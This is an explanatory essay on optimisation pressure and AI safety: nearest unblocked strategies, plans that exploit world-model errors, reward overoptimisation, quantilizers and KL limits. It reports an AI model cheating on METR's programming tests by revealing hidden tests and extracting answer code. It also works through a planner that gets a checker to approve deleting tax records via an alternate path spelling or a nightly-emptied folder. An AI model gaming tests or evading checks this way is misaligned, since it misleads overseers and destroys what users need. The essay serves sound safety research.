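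Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose goal is to make people happy. As it becomes more capable, it discovers that it can give people heroin. The programmers add a large penalty for that, and the best remaining plan uses cocaine. They penalise every drug on the official list, and it starts researching a new one. After they forbid the AI to force any psychoactive drug on anyone, it plans to build a separate machine to do so, then to pay people to do so, and finally to advertise heroin.

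The argument has three preconditions:

- The system searches for plans by their consequences or by some other criterion, so whatever recommended X will also recommend a plan that achieves the same thing.
- The space of plans is too rich for anyone to list all the relevant neighbours of X. In noughts and crosses, a programmer can forbid the centre square and check that no other square serves the same purpose.
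- The system has no complete specification of what people value. Chess is rich, but a chess program knows exactly which final positions are wins, so its programmers don't have to patch its idea of winning.

Similarly, when a government outlaws a profitable practice, businesses often adopt the closest practice that remains legal. Yudkowsky concludes that a system should choose from categories of plans that people have approved, rather than from all conceivable plans minus a list of forbidden ones.

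In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, explains why the replacement behaviour tends to resemble the forbidden one. The forbidden behaviour probably scored highly, since the AI attempted it, so other high-scoring behaviours are likely to be close by. His example is a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. When its owner forbids it to break white vases, it breaks a blue one, and after another patch, a red one. Armstrong suggests treating the patches as examples from which the robot should learn the general rule, but asks whether it could generalise from rules about vases, cats and paintings to one against imprisoning small children.

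Readers disagreed about how hard this would be. One argued that neural networks tend to learn simple rules first, and that a ban on breaking vases is simpler than a ban on breaking white ones. Another replied that the unwanted rule is sometimes the simpler one. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of its rewards is that the button causes them, which gives it a reason to seize the button. A third pointed to Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program, which played a naval war game. Several times, when the rules changed to block its strategy, it found a similar one that the new rules allowed.

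In a discussion attached to Arbital's entry, the researcher Paul Christiano accepts the argument but doubts its practical importance. He thinks a system that maximises one quantity, with ad hoc penalties for bad solutions, is so clearly unworkable that reasonable developers won't build it. Yudkowsky suspects that the alternatives Christiano favours, which act on people's approval, will also maximise something over a rich space once someone works out the details.

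### When edit distance matters again

Edit distance does affect a planner when a small edit barely changes a plan's score or its harm but does change the checker's verdict. Suppose the checker correctly rejects a harmful plan X but accepts an equally harmful plan k edits away. If no edit along the way lowers the score by more than L, the accepted plan scores at least s(X) − Lk. Let S be the score of the best safe plan that the checker accepts. The planner then runs a harmful plan whenever s(X) − Lk > S, or equivalently

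k < (s(X) − S) / L.

The right-hand side works like a perturbation budget, but nobody chose it. It depends on how much the safety rule lowers the best available score and how quickly edits lower the score. Suppose the plan that deletes the tax records frees 60 gigabytes, the best safe plan frees 45, and each edit used to get around the checker reduces the space freed by at most 2 gigabytes. The budget is then 7.5 edits, so the planner will prefer any wrongly accepted variant within seven edits to the best safe plan. A certificate with a radius of seven edits around the rejected plan would rule out every such variant.

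The certificate wouldn't rule out plans further away that score just as well. The table lists some plans for the server, and the checker accepts all but the first. Moving the folder frees its space overnight, and the planner counts that space.

| Plan | Steps changed from the rejected plan | Gigabytes freed | Tax records | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete /data/tax/2019 | 0 | 60 | lost | reject |
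| Delete /data/./tax/2019, another spelling of the same path | 1 | 60 | lost | accept |
| Move the folder to one that the server empties nightly | 1 | 60 | lost | accept |
| Do all the work with different commands, including the deletion | 20 | 60 | lost | accept |
| Delete a temporary folder instead | 1 | 45 | kept | accept |

The alternative spelling is the closest match to an adversarial image. It changes two characters, which changes the verdict but not the score or the damage. But the planner scores this plan and the complete rewrite equally, because both free the same amount of space. The only safe plan in the table is also one step away, and the planner rejects it because it frees 15 gigabytes less. "Nearest" in "nearest unblocked strategy" therefore has to mean nearest in what the plan achieves, which can be very different from nearest in the number of changed steps.

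Edits also matter if the planner works by editing. A planner that repeatedly changes one step of its best plan so far will reach the alternative spelling long before the complete rewrite. A planner that writes each plan from scratch may find either. In both cases, the search algorithm determines the relevant distance, rather than a limit on an attacker.

### Optimising a model instead of the world

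Engineers face the same problem in *offline model-based optimisation*. They want a design that scores well, such as a molecule that binds to a target, but can't test new designs while they search. They have only a fixed set of past designs with measured scores. As *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025) explains, a common method is to train a neural network on those designs to predict the score, then search for a design with a high predicted score.

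The search can leave the region where the network's predictions are reliable. *Diversity By Design* (2025) notes that the network may overestimate designs unlike its training examples, and that ordinary optimisers often exploit this. The best designs may lie outside the reliable region, because the data contain few or no designs as good as the one the engineers want. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) regards this difficulty as central.

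Low average error on the existing data isn't enough to prevent this. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) identifies the mismatch between the training data and near-optimal designs as the main source of error in the final result. It also proves tighter guarantees for networks trained to rank designs than for networks trained to predict their exact scores. This fits the planner's condition, which depends only on which plan scores highest.

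### Plans that exploit a world model

Planning with a *world model* gives more direct evidence about sequences of actions. A world model is a neural network that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an action. To reach a goal, a planner feeds the model a sequence of actions, compares the predicted final state with the goal, and changes the actions to bring the two closer. The planner relies only on predictions until the agent acts.

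In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) tested a planner that follows the gradient of a world model's predicted distance to the goal with respect to the actions, much as an image attack follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. They measured the *model-simulator gap*, which is the true distance from the goal after running the plan in a simulator minus the distance the world model predicts. On a maze task, the gap grew as planning continued, because the predicted distance fell but the true distance did not.

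Their remedy was to train the model on states and actions that had been changed slightly, within an L∞ norm ball, in the direction that most increased its prediction error. They made these changes with the sign-of-the-gradient attack that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced for images. With the model trained this way, gradient planning matched or beat a sampling-based planner in a tenth of the time. A norm ball makes sense here because the states and movements are lists of real numbers, but it limits only the training examples, not the actions the planner can choose. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) instead blocks the gradient through the states, so that the optimiser can't use misleading directions there.

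The sampling-based planner, the cross-entropy method (CEM), had almost no gap in the maze. CEM tries a batch of random action sequences, keeps the ones with the lowest predicted cost, and draws the next batch from a distribution fitted to them. It uses no gradients, but that may not make it safe from this problem.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, found that further optimization can make plans less likely to succeed even as their predicted cost falls. They call a plan adversarial if the world model predicts that it reaches the goal but it fails when executed. In one task, an agent had to pass through a door in a wall. The cross-entropy method (CEM) tried 300 action sequences per round, and the researchers ran its current plan in a simulator after every round. The share of problems solved peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after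 60, while the predicted cost kept falling.

They repeated the test with 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved at some point in the search, and the other six lost at most 8%. The table shows six of the 13. MPPI is another sampling-based planner.

| World model and task | Planner | Problems solved at some round | Share that the final plan fails |
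|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, wall | MPPI | 111 | 68% |
| DINO-WM, wall | CEM | 122 | 52% |
| LeWM, robot arm reaching a target | CEM | 137 | 47% |
| LeWM, moving a cube | CEM | 152 | 16% |
| LeWM, two rooms | CEM | 165 | 7% |
| DINO-WM, maze | CEM | 50 | 0% |

The last row is consistent with the earlier finding about CEM, since Agrawal and colleagues measured their gap in the same kind of maze. Whether a planner exploits its model seems to depend on the model's particular errors as well as on the search method. In the wall task's training data, the recorded positions moved only half as far as the agent did in the pictures, so the world model underestimated how far an action would carry the agent. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, the share of lost problems fell from 52% to 5%.

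These results resemble the case of rare, large errors. Early in the search, the sequences with lower predicted costs also had lower true costs. At round 10 on the wall task, about 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. By round 20, only 44% did, so CEM was choosing mostly based on the model's errors.

Limiting actions to the range of the training data reduced the share of lost problems on the wall task from 52% to 37%, but left it at 16% on the cube task. There, the planner combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model predicted wrongly. On the wall task, the predicted cost barely separated failed plans from successful ones, with an AUC of 0.51, where 0.5 is chance.

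Tian and colleagues found a helpful test that compares a plan with the states predicted for it. They trained a small network to infer the actions from the predicted states, and penalised plans whose actions didn't match. With this penalty, CEM solved 76% of the wall problems after 30 rounds. After 60 rounds, its success rate fell to 65%, compared with 28% without the penalty. On the cube task, the extra rounds didn't lower the success rate.

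The paper compares these plans with a mosaic of coloured blocks that an image classifier labels a tabby cat with 99% confidence. The mosaic looks nothing like a cat, and it isn't a small change to any photograph. This kind of image attack is the closest match to planning, as it also has no starting point or budget. The match is imperfect because these planners chose real-numbered movements rather than commands from a list. Agents also usually replan as they go, which hides some of the failures. On the wall task, CEM solved 88% of problems when it stopped each search after 10 rounds and could make a second plan.

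### An agent that passed tests by cheating

Software agents choose commands, so they are closer to the agent on the server. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on programming tasks in June 2026. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. In one case, it hid code in a preliminary submission to reveal the tests that would decide its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

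The result depends heavily on how the evaluators treat these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Discarding the attempts left several of the most informative long tasks with no data. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, and it notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Still, the size of the gap shows that high-scoring errors can matter a great deal even when actions are discrete. A submission that reveals the hidden tests can get full marks without solving the task, so its advantage is even larger than that of deleting the tax folder on the server. The definition of cheating doesn't mention how much a submission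 differs from an honest one, and doesn't need to.

### Does a planner look for the mistakes?

CEM keeps the plans that look best under its world model, and sometimes they look best only because the model is wrong, though CEM has no goal of fooling it. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* that capable agents don't have to choose plans this way. He objects to building an agent that aims to find plans an evaluator rates highly. Such an agent has a reason to seek out the evaluator's mistakes, because a mistaken high rating satisfies its aim as well as a deserved one.

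Turner compares two children. One cares about working hard, and the other cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as working hard. While they are young, they may behave alike. As the second child gets cleverer, he has more reason to look for things his mother would wrongly rate highly. The first child has no use for such tricks, because they involve no work. The mother's ratings can keep the second child working only if they are correct for every plan he could ever think of, which Turner considers hopeless. A related essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard*, calls such robust grading unnecessary as well as extremely hard.

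On the server, the difference is between an agent whose objective is to get the checker's approval and one whose objective is to keep the tax records. If both discover that the checker accepts the path /data/./tax/2019, the first can use it to get a deletion approved, but the second has no reason to, since the records would still be gone. A planner that maximises free space and treats the checker as an obstacle has the same reason to use the path as the first agent, because the records don't count in its score.

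Turner accepts that any agent can choose a plan by mistake, but argues that an agent with the right values would try to avoid such mistakes, including in how it plans. If it can reflect on its own thinking, it can predict that rating every conceivable plan and choosing the highest-rated would probably select a bad plan that it had overrated, so it would search in some other way. Turner also argues that values needn't be exact to work. A person who likes sweets has thousands of small habits that lead to eating them, and would still like sweets without some of them. He admits that he has no satisfactory program for such a planner.

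Critics reply that changing the agent's motives doesn't remove the selection. Any agent that achieves difficult things needs plans that are far from random, and something has to select them. Turner observes that people usually consider only a few plans, but the critics want to know where those few came from. In the million-plan example, if the planner compares three plans drawn at random, the harmful one is among them about three times in a million. But if it divides the million into three groups and compares the best accepted plan from each, a harmful plan with a bonus of 6 standard deviations wins 87% of the time, exactly as before, even though the final choice is among only three plans. Training can also do this earlier selection, by teaching the agent to propose plans that score well.

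The critics also doubt that training would give an agent exactly the intended values. Suppose developers reward an AI for making diamonds but sometimes mistakenly reward it for pictures of diamonds. It might come to value the pictures and pursue them without trying to fool anyone. Turner agrees that an agent with the wrong values is dangerous, but he regards that as a separate problem. An agent built around an evaluator could also learn the wrong aim, so in his view it has both problems. The critics answer that people would use similar methods to prevent both, which makes it hard to say in advance which design is safer.

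Critics and defenders of Turner also disagree about borderline cases. Critics imagine an agent that values diamonds and discovers a cheaper process that adds a few impurities. It has so many diamonds to make that even a tiny saving is worthwhile, so it considers whether the result still counts as a diamond. Its search for savings keeps testing the edges of its concept, and it may end up making something its developers wouldn't call a diamond. Turner's defenders reply that such an agent would notice the doubtful case and look for a saving that didn't raise the question, because it has learned to make diamonds and has no particular reason to look for loopholes in the concept. The critics are less confident, because the agent might see a change as a clever improvement when its developers would see it as a loophole.

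For the critics, an evaluator can have errors as long as the planner can't find and exploit them. A strong evaluator may therefore be safe with a weak planner but unsafe once the planner improves.

The world-model experiments support part of each position. CEM exploits errors even though it has no motives, so removing the wish to fool an evaluator isn't enough to prevent exploitation. But CEM also picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost without checking whether the prediction is reliable, which is the kind of planning Turner advises against. GPT-5.6 Sol is a harder case because METR's figures don't distinguish between two explanations. The model may have cheated because its aim was a high score, or because training had rewarded it for passing tests and left it with the wrong values.

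## Can a small change be defined by probability instead of edits?

A planner that compares a million plans can settle on one that almost nobody would have written. One way to prevent this is to define a small change by probability, which needs no measure of distance between plans. The definition starts with a *base distribution*, the distribution of plans that some source, such as a model that imitates the company's engineers, produces before any optimisation. Optimisation makes some of these plans more likely and others less likely, and the change is small if the planner's distribution stays close to the base distribution.

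A plan p has base probability π₀(p), and the planner runs it with probability π(p). One way to keep the two distributions close is to require π(p) ≤ r · π₀(p) for every plan, where r is the *ratio limit*.

### Picking at random from the best plans

Jessica Taylor proposed a planner of this kind, the *quantilizer*. It ranks the base plans by score and runs one at random from the top fraction q. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by MIRI, the research institute where she worked, describes it as a compromise between imitating people and maximising a score. With q = 1, it copies the base distribution, and as q approaches 0, it comes closer to always running the highest-scoring plan that distribution can produce.

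Plans in the top fraction become 1/q times as likely as before, and all other plans get a probability of 0. (A plan on the cut-off gets whatever probability is left.) The quantilizer therefore obeys a ratio limit of 1/q. Let c(p) be the harm that plan p does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides of π(p) ≤ π₀(p)/q by c(p) and adding up over all plans gives

Σ π(p)c(p) ≤ (1/q) · Σ π₀(p)c(p).

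A quantilizer with q = 0.01 therefore does at most 100 times as much harm on average as the base distribution. The bound holds no matter how poorly the score reflects what people want, and nobody has to identify the harmful plans. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A planner that always picks the highest-scoring apple might pick the rotten one every time.

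If we know only that the base distribution's average harm is k, no other planner with a quantilizer's guarantee can have a higher average score. In the worst case, all the harm comes from the plan whose probability the planner raises most. If the planner makes that plan r times as likely as it is under the base distribution, the average harm is rk. To guarantee average harm of at most k/q, a planner must therefore make no plan more than 1/q times as likely. A quantilizer gets the highest average score within that limit by making the top-scoring plans 1/q times as likely until their probabilities add up to 1.

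Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee depends on hidden effects being mostly bad. If plans can also have unlimited hidden benefits, the base distribution's average may look acceptable only because benefits cancel harms, and a quantilizer may select only the harmful plans. In that case, only copying the base distribution has a guarantee.

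Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to move forward, but its score rewarded leaning forward. Quantilizers did better on the true objective than ordinary reinforcement learning in all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only with the robot, at q = 0.01. In a pinball game, the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee, they did somewhat worse than imitation. These quantilizers were neural networks trained on a sample of demonstrations, so they only approximated the planner in the theorem.

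### Best-of-n sampling

A simpler method is *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n plans from the base distribution and runs the one with the highest score. It can run a bad plan only if at least one of the n is bad. If each draw has probability ε of being bad, the chance of running a bad plan is at most nε, whatever the scores are.

The same limit applies to every individual plan. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact distribution when no two plans have the same score:

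π(p) = F(p)ⁿ − F⁻(p)ⁿ.

F(p) is the probability that a base plan scores no higher than p, and F⁻(p) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. Their difference is π₀(p). The slope of uⁿ is at most n when u is between 0 and 1, so π(p) is at most n · π₀(p). Best-of-100 therefore limits the ratio π(p)/π₀(p) to 100, the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

The harmful plan with a bonus of 6 standard deviations scored highest in 87% of searches over a million plans. Best-of-100 would draw it in only about 1 in 10,000 searches, however large its bonus.

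### The KL penalty

Developers of language models often use a different limit. They train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. To stop the language model from drifting too far, they subtract a penalty based on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from the original model:

D(π‖π₀) = Σ π(p) · ln(π(p) / π₀(p)).

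D is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities, measured in nats. Training maximises the average reward minus β · D, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence from the base distribution of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, a formula researchers had often treated as exact. For example, if the base distribution contains only two equally likely answers, the divergence can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, however large n is.

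A KL limit is much weaker than a ratio limit at preventing rare harm. Suppose bad plans, such as those that delete the tax records and still pass the checker, have a base rate of 1 in 10,000. Best-of-100 sampling runs a bad plan at most 100 × 0.0001 = 1% of the time. Its KL divergence is at most ln 100 − 0.99, or 3.615 nats.

Now consider a policy limited only by that divergence. If it runs bad plans a share α of the time and otherwise leaves the relative odds unchanged, its divergence is

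D = α · ln(α / 0.0001) + (1 − α) · ln((1 − α) / 0.9999).

With α = 0.4675, the two terms are 0.4675 × 8.450 = 3.950 and 0.5325 × (−0.630) = −0.335, which add up to 3.615. The policy can therefore run a bad plan about 47% of the time. This makes bad plans 4,675 times as likely as before, but the logarithm of that factor is only 8.45.

| n | Most often best-of-n can run a bad plan | KL divergence in nats | Most often a policy with that divergence can |
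|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.40 | 21% |
| 100 | 1% | 3.62 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 5.91 | 71% |

The last column gives the worst case, but a planner that maximises its score will approach it if the bad plans score far above the rest. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 1% would require a KL limit of about 0.036 nats, a hundredth of the divergence of best-of-100.

### Reward that rises and then falls

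Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of this kind of optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised a language model against the smaller ones, and tracked how the large model scored the language model's outputs, treating that score as the true reward.

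The true reward first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the curve for best-of-n was

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. This peaks at d = α/2β. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from tests with n up to 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve but used far more KL divergence to reach the same reward. The KL penalty didn't improve the true reward achieved at a given divergence and acted much like stopping training early, although this may depend on the training settings.

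Methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, also overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods' results well.

More recent work examines how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If a policy has a KL budget of K and people have made M comparisons between answers, its average gain in true reward is at most

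σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2sM))),

where s is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given request. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, so even a perfect method can only pick the best of those. Beyond a certain point, a larger KL budget can't raise the true reward, and the point moves only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Multiplying the data by 500 extends the useful budget by at most about 6.2 nats.

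To test this, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and varied M from 600 to 300,000. The best true reward that best-of-n achieved, with n up to 8,192, grew in proportion to √ln M, as predicted. For the smallest reward model, ln M fitted almost equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that growth is slow.

All these experiments measure average reward. A plan that destroys the tax records once in 10,000 runs would hardly change the average, so the curves don't show whether either kind of limit prevents rare disasters.

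### When the errors have heavy tails

A KL limit can fail completely if the score contains rare but enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for *heavy-tailed* errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as they get larger. A policy can then achieve any average score with almost no KL divergence, while the true value of its plans stays the same.

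Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion plans. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises its average score by at least 10, with a KL divergence from the base policy of about 0.15 nats. Errors above a million have a base probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Producing them once in 100,000 plans also raises the average by at least 10, but the divergence is about 0.0003 nats. If errors follow a bell curve instead, the divergence needed for the same gain increases as t grows, because the base probability falls much faster.

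A ratio limit prevents the trick. With a limit of 100, errors above 1,000 can occur at most once in ten million plans. But the limit doesn't make the search useful. Kwa and colleagues also study a planner that, much like a quantilizer, picks at random among plans whose score exceeds a threshold. If the errors are heavy-tailed enough and independent of true value, raising the threshold eventually leaves the chosen plans with an average true value no higher than the base average.

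The two reward models they tested mostly appeared to have light tails. They also searched for high-scoring token sequences with a faster version of the GCG attack. The best sequence they found was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats from the base model and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. A probability limit therefore works well against the gibberish that discrete attacks often produce, but a harmful plan that reads like ordinary work requires much less divergence.

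If the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, weakening the KL penalty lets true value grow without limit. Gao and colleagues saw true value fall instead, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to errors that depend on true value. For example, if the reward model makes large mistakes only on mediocre answers, selecting for high scores will select mediocre answers.

### If the base distribution contains the harm

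Both kinds of limit depend on the quality of the base distribution. If 5% of base plans include an old script that engineers still run, and the script deletes records the company must keep, best-of-100 could run such a plan 99% of the time. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution would come from. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, considers a language model trained on human writing and asked to act as a good person. The model might instead imitate someone who only believes they are good, or a deceptive AI.

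A commenter replied that quantilizers were only meant to be safer than maximisers, not safer than the base distribution. The company can also measure the rate of bad plans in the base distribution before it runs any planner. If it examines 30,000 randomly chosen base plans and finds no bad ones, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. People still have to judge these plans, but they are ordinary plans that the planner hasn't selected for their ability to pass review.

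*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) warns that training with a KL penalty tends to amplify an imitating model's simple behaviours instead of behaviour typical of the people it imitates. It suggests a stricter base model, a pessimistic imitator that assigns less probability to anything those people might not do. If this model gives a plan a probability of 0, the planner cannot run that plan under either a ratio limit or a finite KL limit. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a model efficiently, so the paper has no experiments on it.

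### Long plans and repeated plans

A limit on each step gets weaker as a plan gets longer, because the ratios multiply. Suppose the planner may make each command up to 10% more likely than the base model would. A 20-step plan can then become 6.7 times as likely, and a 100-step plan nearly 14,000 times. If the base model produces the longer plan with probability 1 in 10,000, the upper bound on the planner's probability exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. KL divergence adds up over the steps instead of multiplying, but a planner can use the entire allowed divergence on one decisive command.

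The solution is to limit how much more likely the complete plan can become. Picking the best of 100 complete plans makes any given plan at most 100 times as likely, whatever its length. To guarantee the same bound with a limit on each step, the planner could make each command in a 1,000-step plan at most 0.46% more likely.

Agents usually make new plans as they see results, and each plan gets a new budget. Suppose 1 in 100 of Monday's base plans deletes the backup of the tax records, and 1 in 100 of Tuesday's deletes the originals. Either deletion is harmless by itself, and if the choices are independent, both happen in only 1 week in 10,000 under the base distribution. A planner that uses best-of-100 each day has a 63% chance of finding that day's deletion among its samples. If it picks each deletion it finds because deleting frees a lot of space, it loses the records in 40% of weeks. MIRI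 likewise reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to such problems by choosing a whole policy at once and treating the unknown harm as a penalty in the reward function. It gives a polynomial-time algorithm. The company would still need to model the server's states well enough to record that the backup is gone.

### The cost of a tight limit

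A ratio limit restricts excellent plans as much as terrible ones. If the base distribution produces an excellent plan once in a million plans, a planner with a ratio limit of 100 can produce it at most once in 10,000. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that limited optimisation will reduce performance too much to be a worthwhile safeguard, because it restricts all of an agent's planning.

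Improving plans by sampling also takes a lot of compute. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 plans is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Taking 10,000 times as many samples, a million in all, raises that to only 4.9. A developer could avoid repeating the sampling on every run by training a new model on the selected plans. But if the planner then applies best-of-100 to the new model, the ratio limit relative to the original model is 10,000.

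The loss of performance may matter less when the score is unreliable, since further optimisation eventually stops improving the true result. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that under certain conditions a highly capable AI with a fixed, misspecified objective tends to cause a catastrophe, even though random behaviour would be safe. They also find that limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable results, though finding that amount for a real system is a separate problem.

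The choice of limit greatly affects how much the average score can improve under the same safety guarantee. If scores follow a bell curve, a KL limit strict enough to guarantee at most 1% bad plans allows an average gain of at most √(2 × 0.036), or 0.27 standard deviations. Best-of-100 gives the same guarantee with an average gain of 2.5 standard deviations.

### Which job does a probability limit do?

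Two plans can meet the same probability limit and have different correct verdicts. The plan that deletes the temporary folder and the plan that deletes the tax records may both have a reasonable base probability, and the limit doesn't distinguish the safe one from the harmful one. It bounds how often harmful plans run, and calculating that bound requires a base rate of harm rather than a correct verdict on every plan.

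It also provides little of the geometry that theorems about adversarial examples use, because it compares two distributions and doesn't define neighbouring plans or a decision boundary. Linux and Windows plans may differ at every step, but if the base distribution produces Windows plans 1% of the time, always producing them requires a probability ratio of only 100.

A probability limit works well on the planner, because rewriting a harmful plan with different commands doesn't help the planner evade it. But it doesn't constrain an intruder, who can submit one carefully chosen plan without sampling anything. A checker that receives only the finished plan can't tell whether it was the best of 100 samples or the best of a million, so the company has to enforce the limit where the planner does its sampling.
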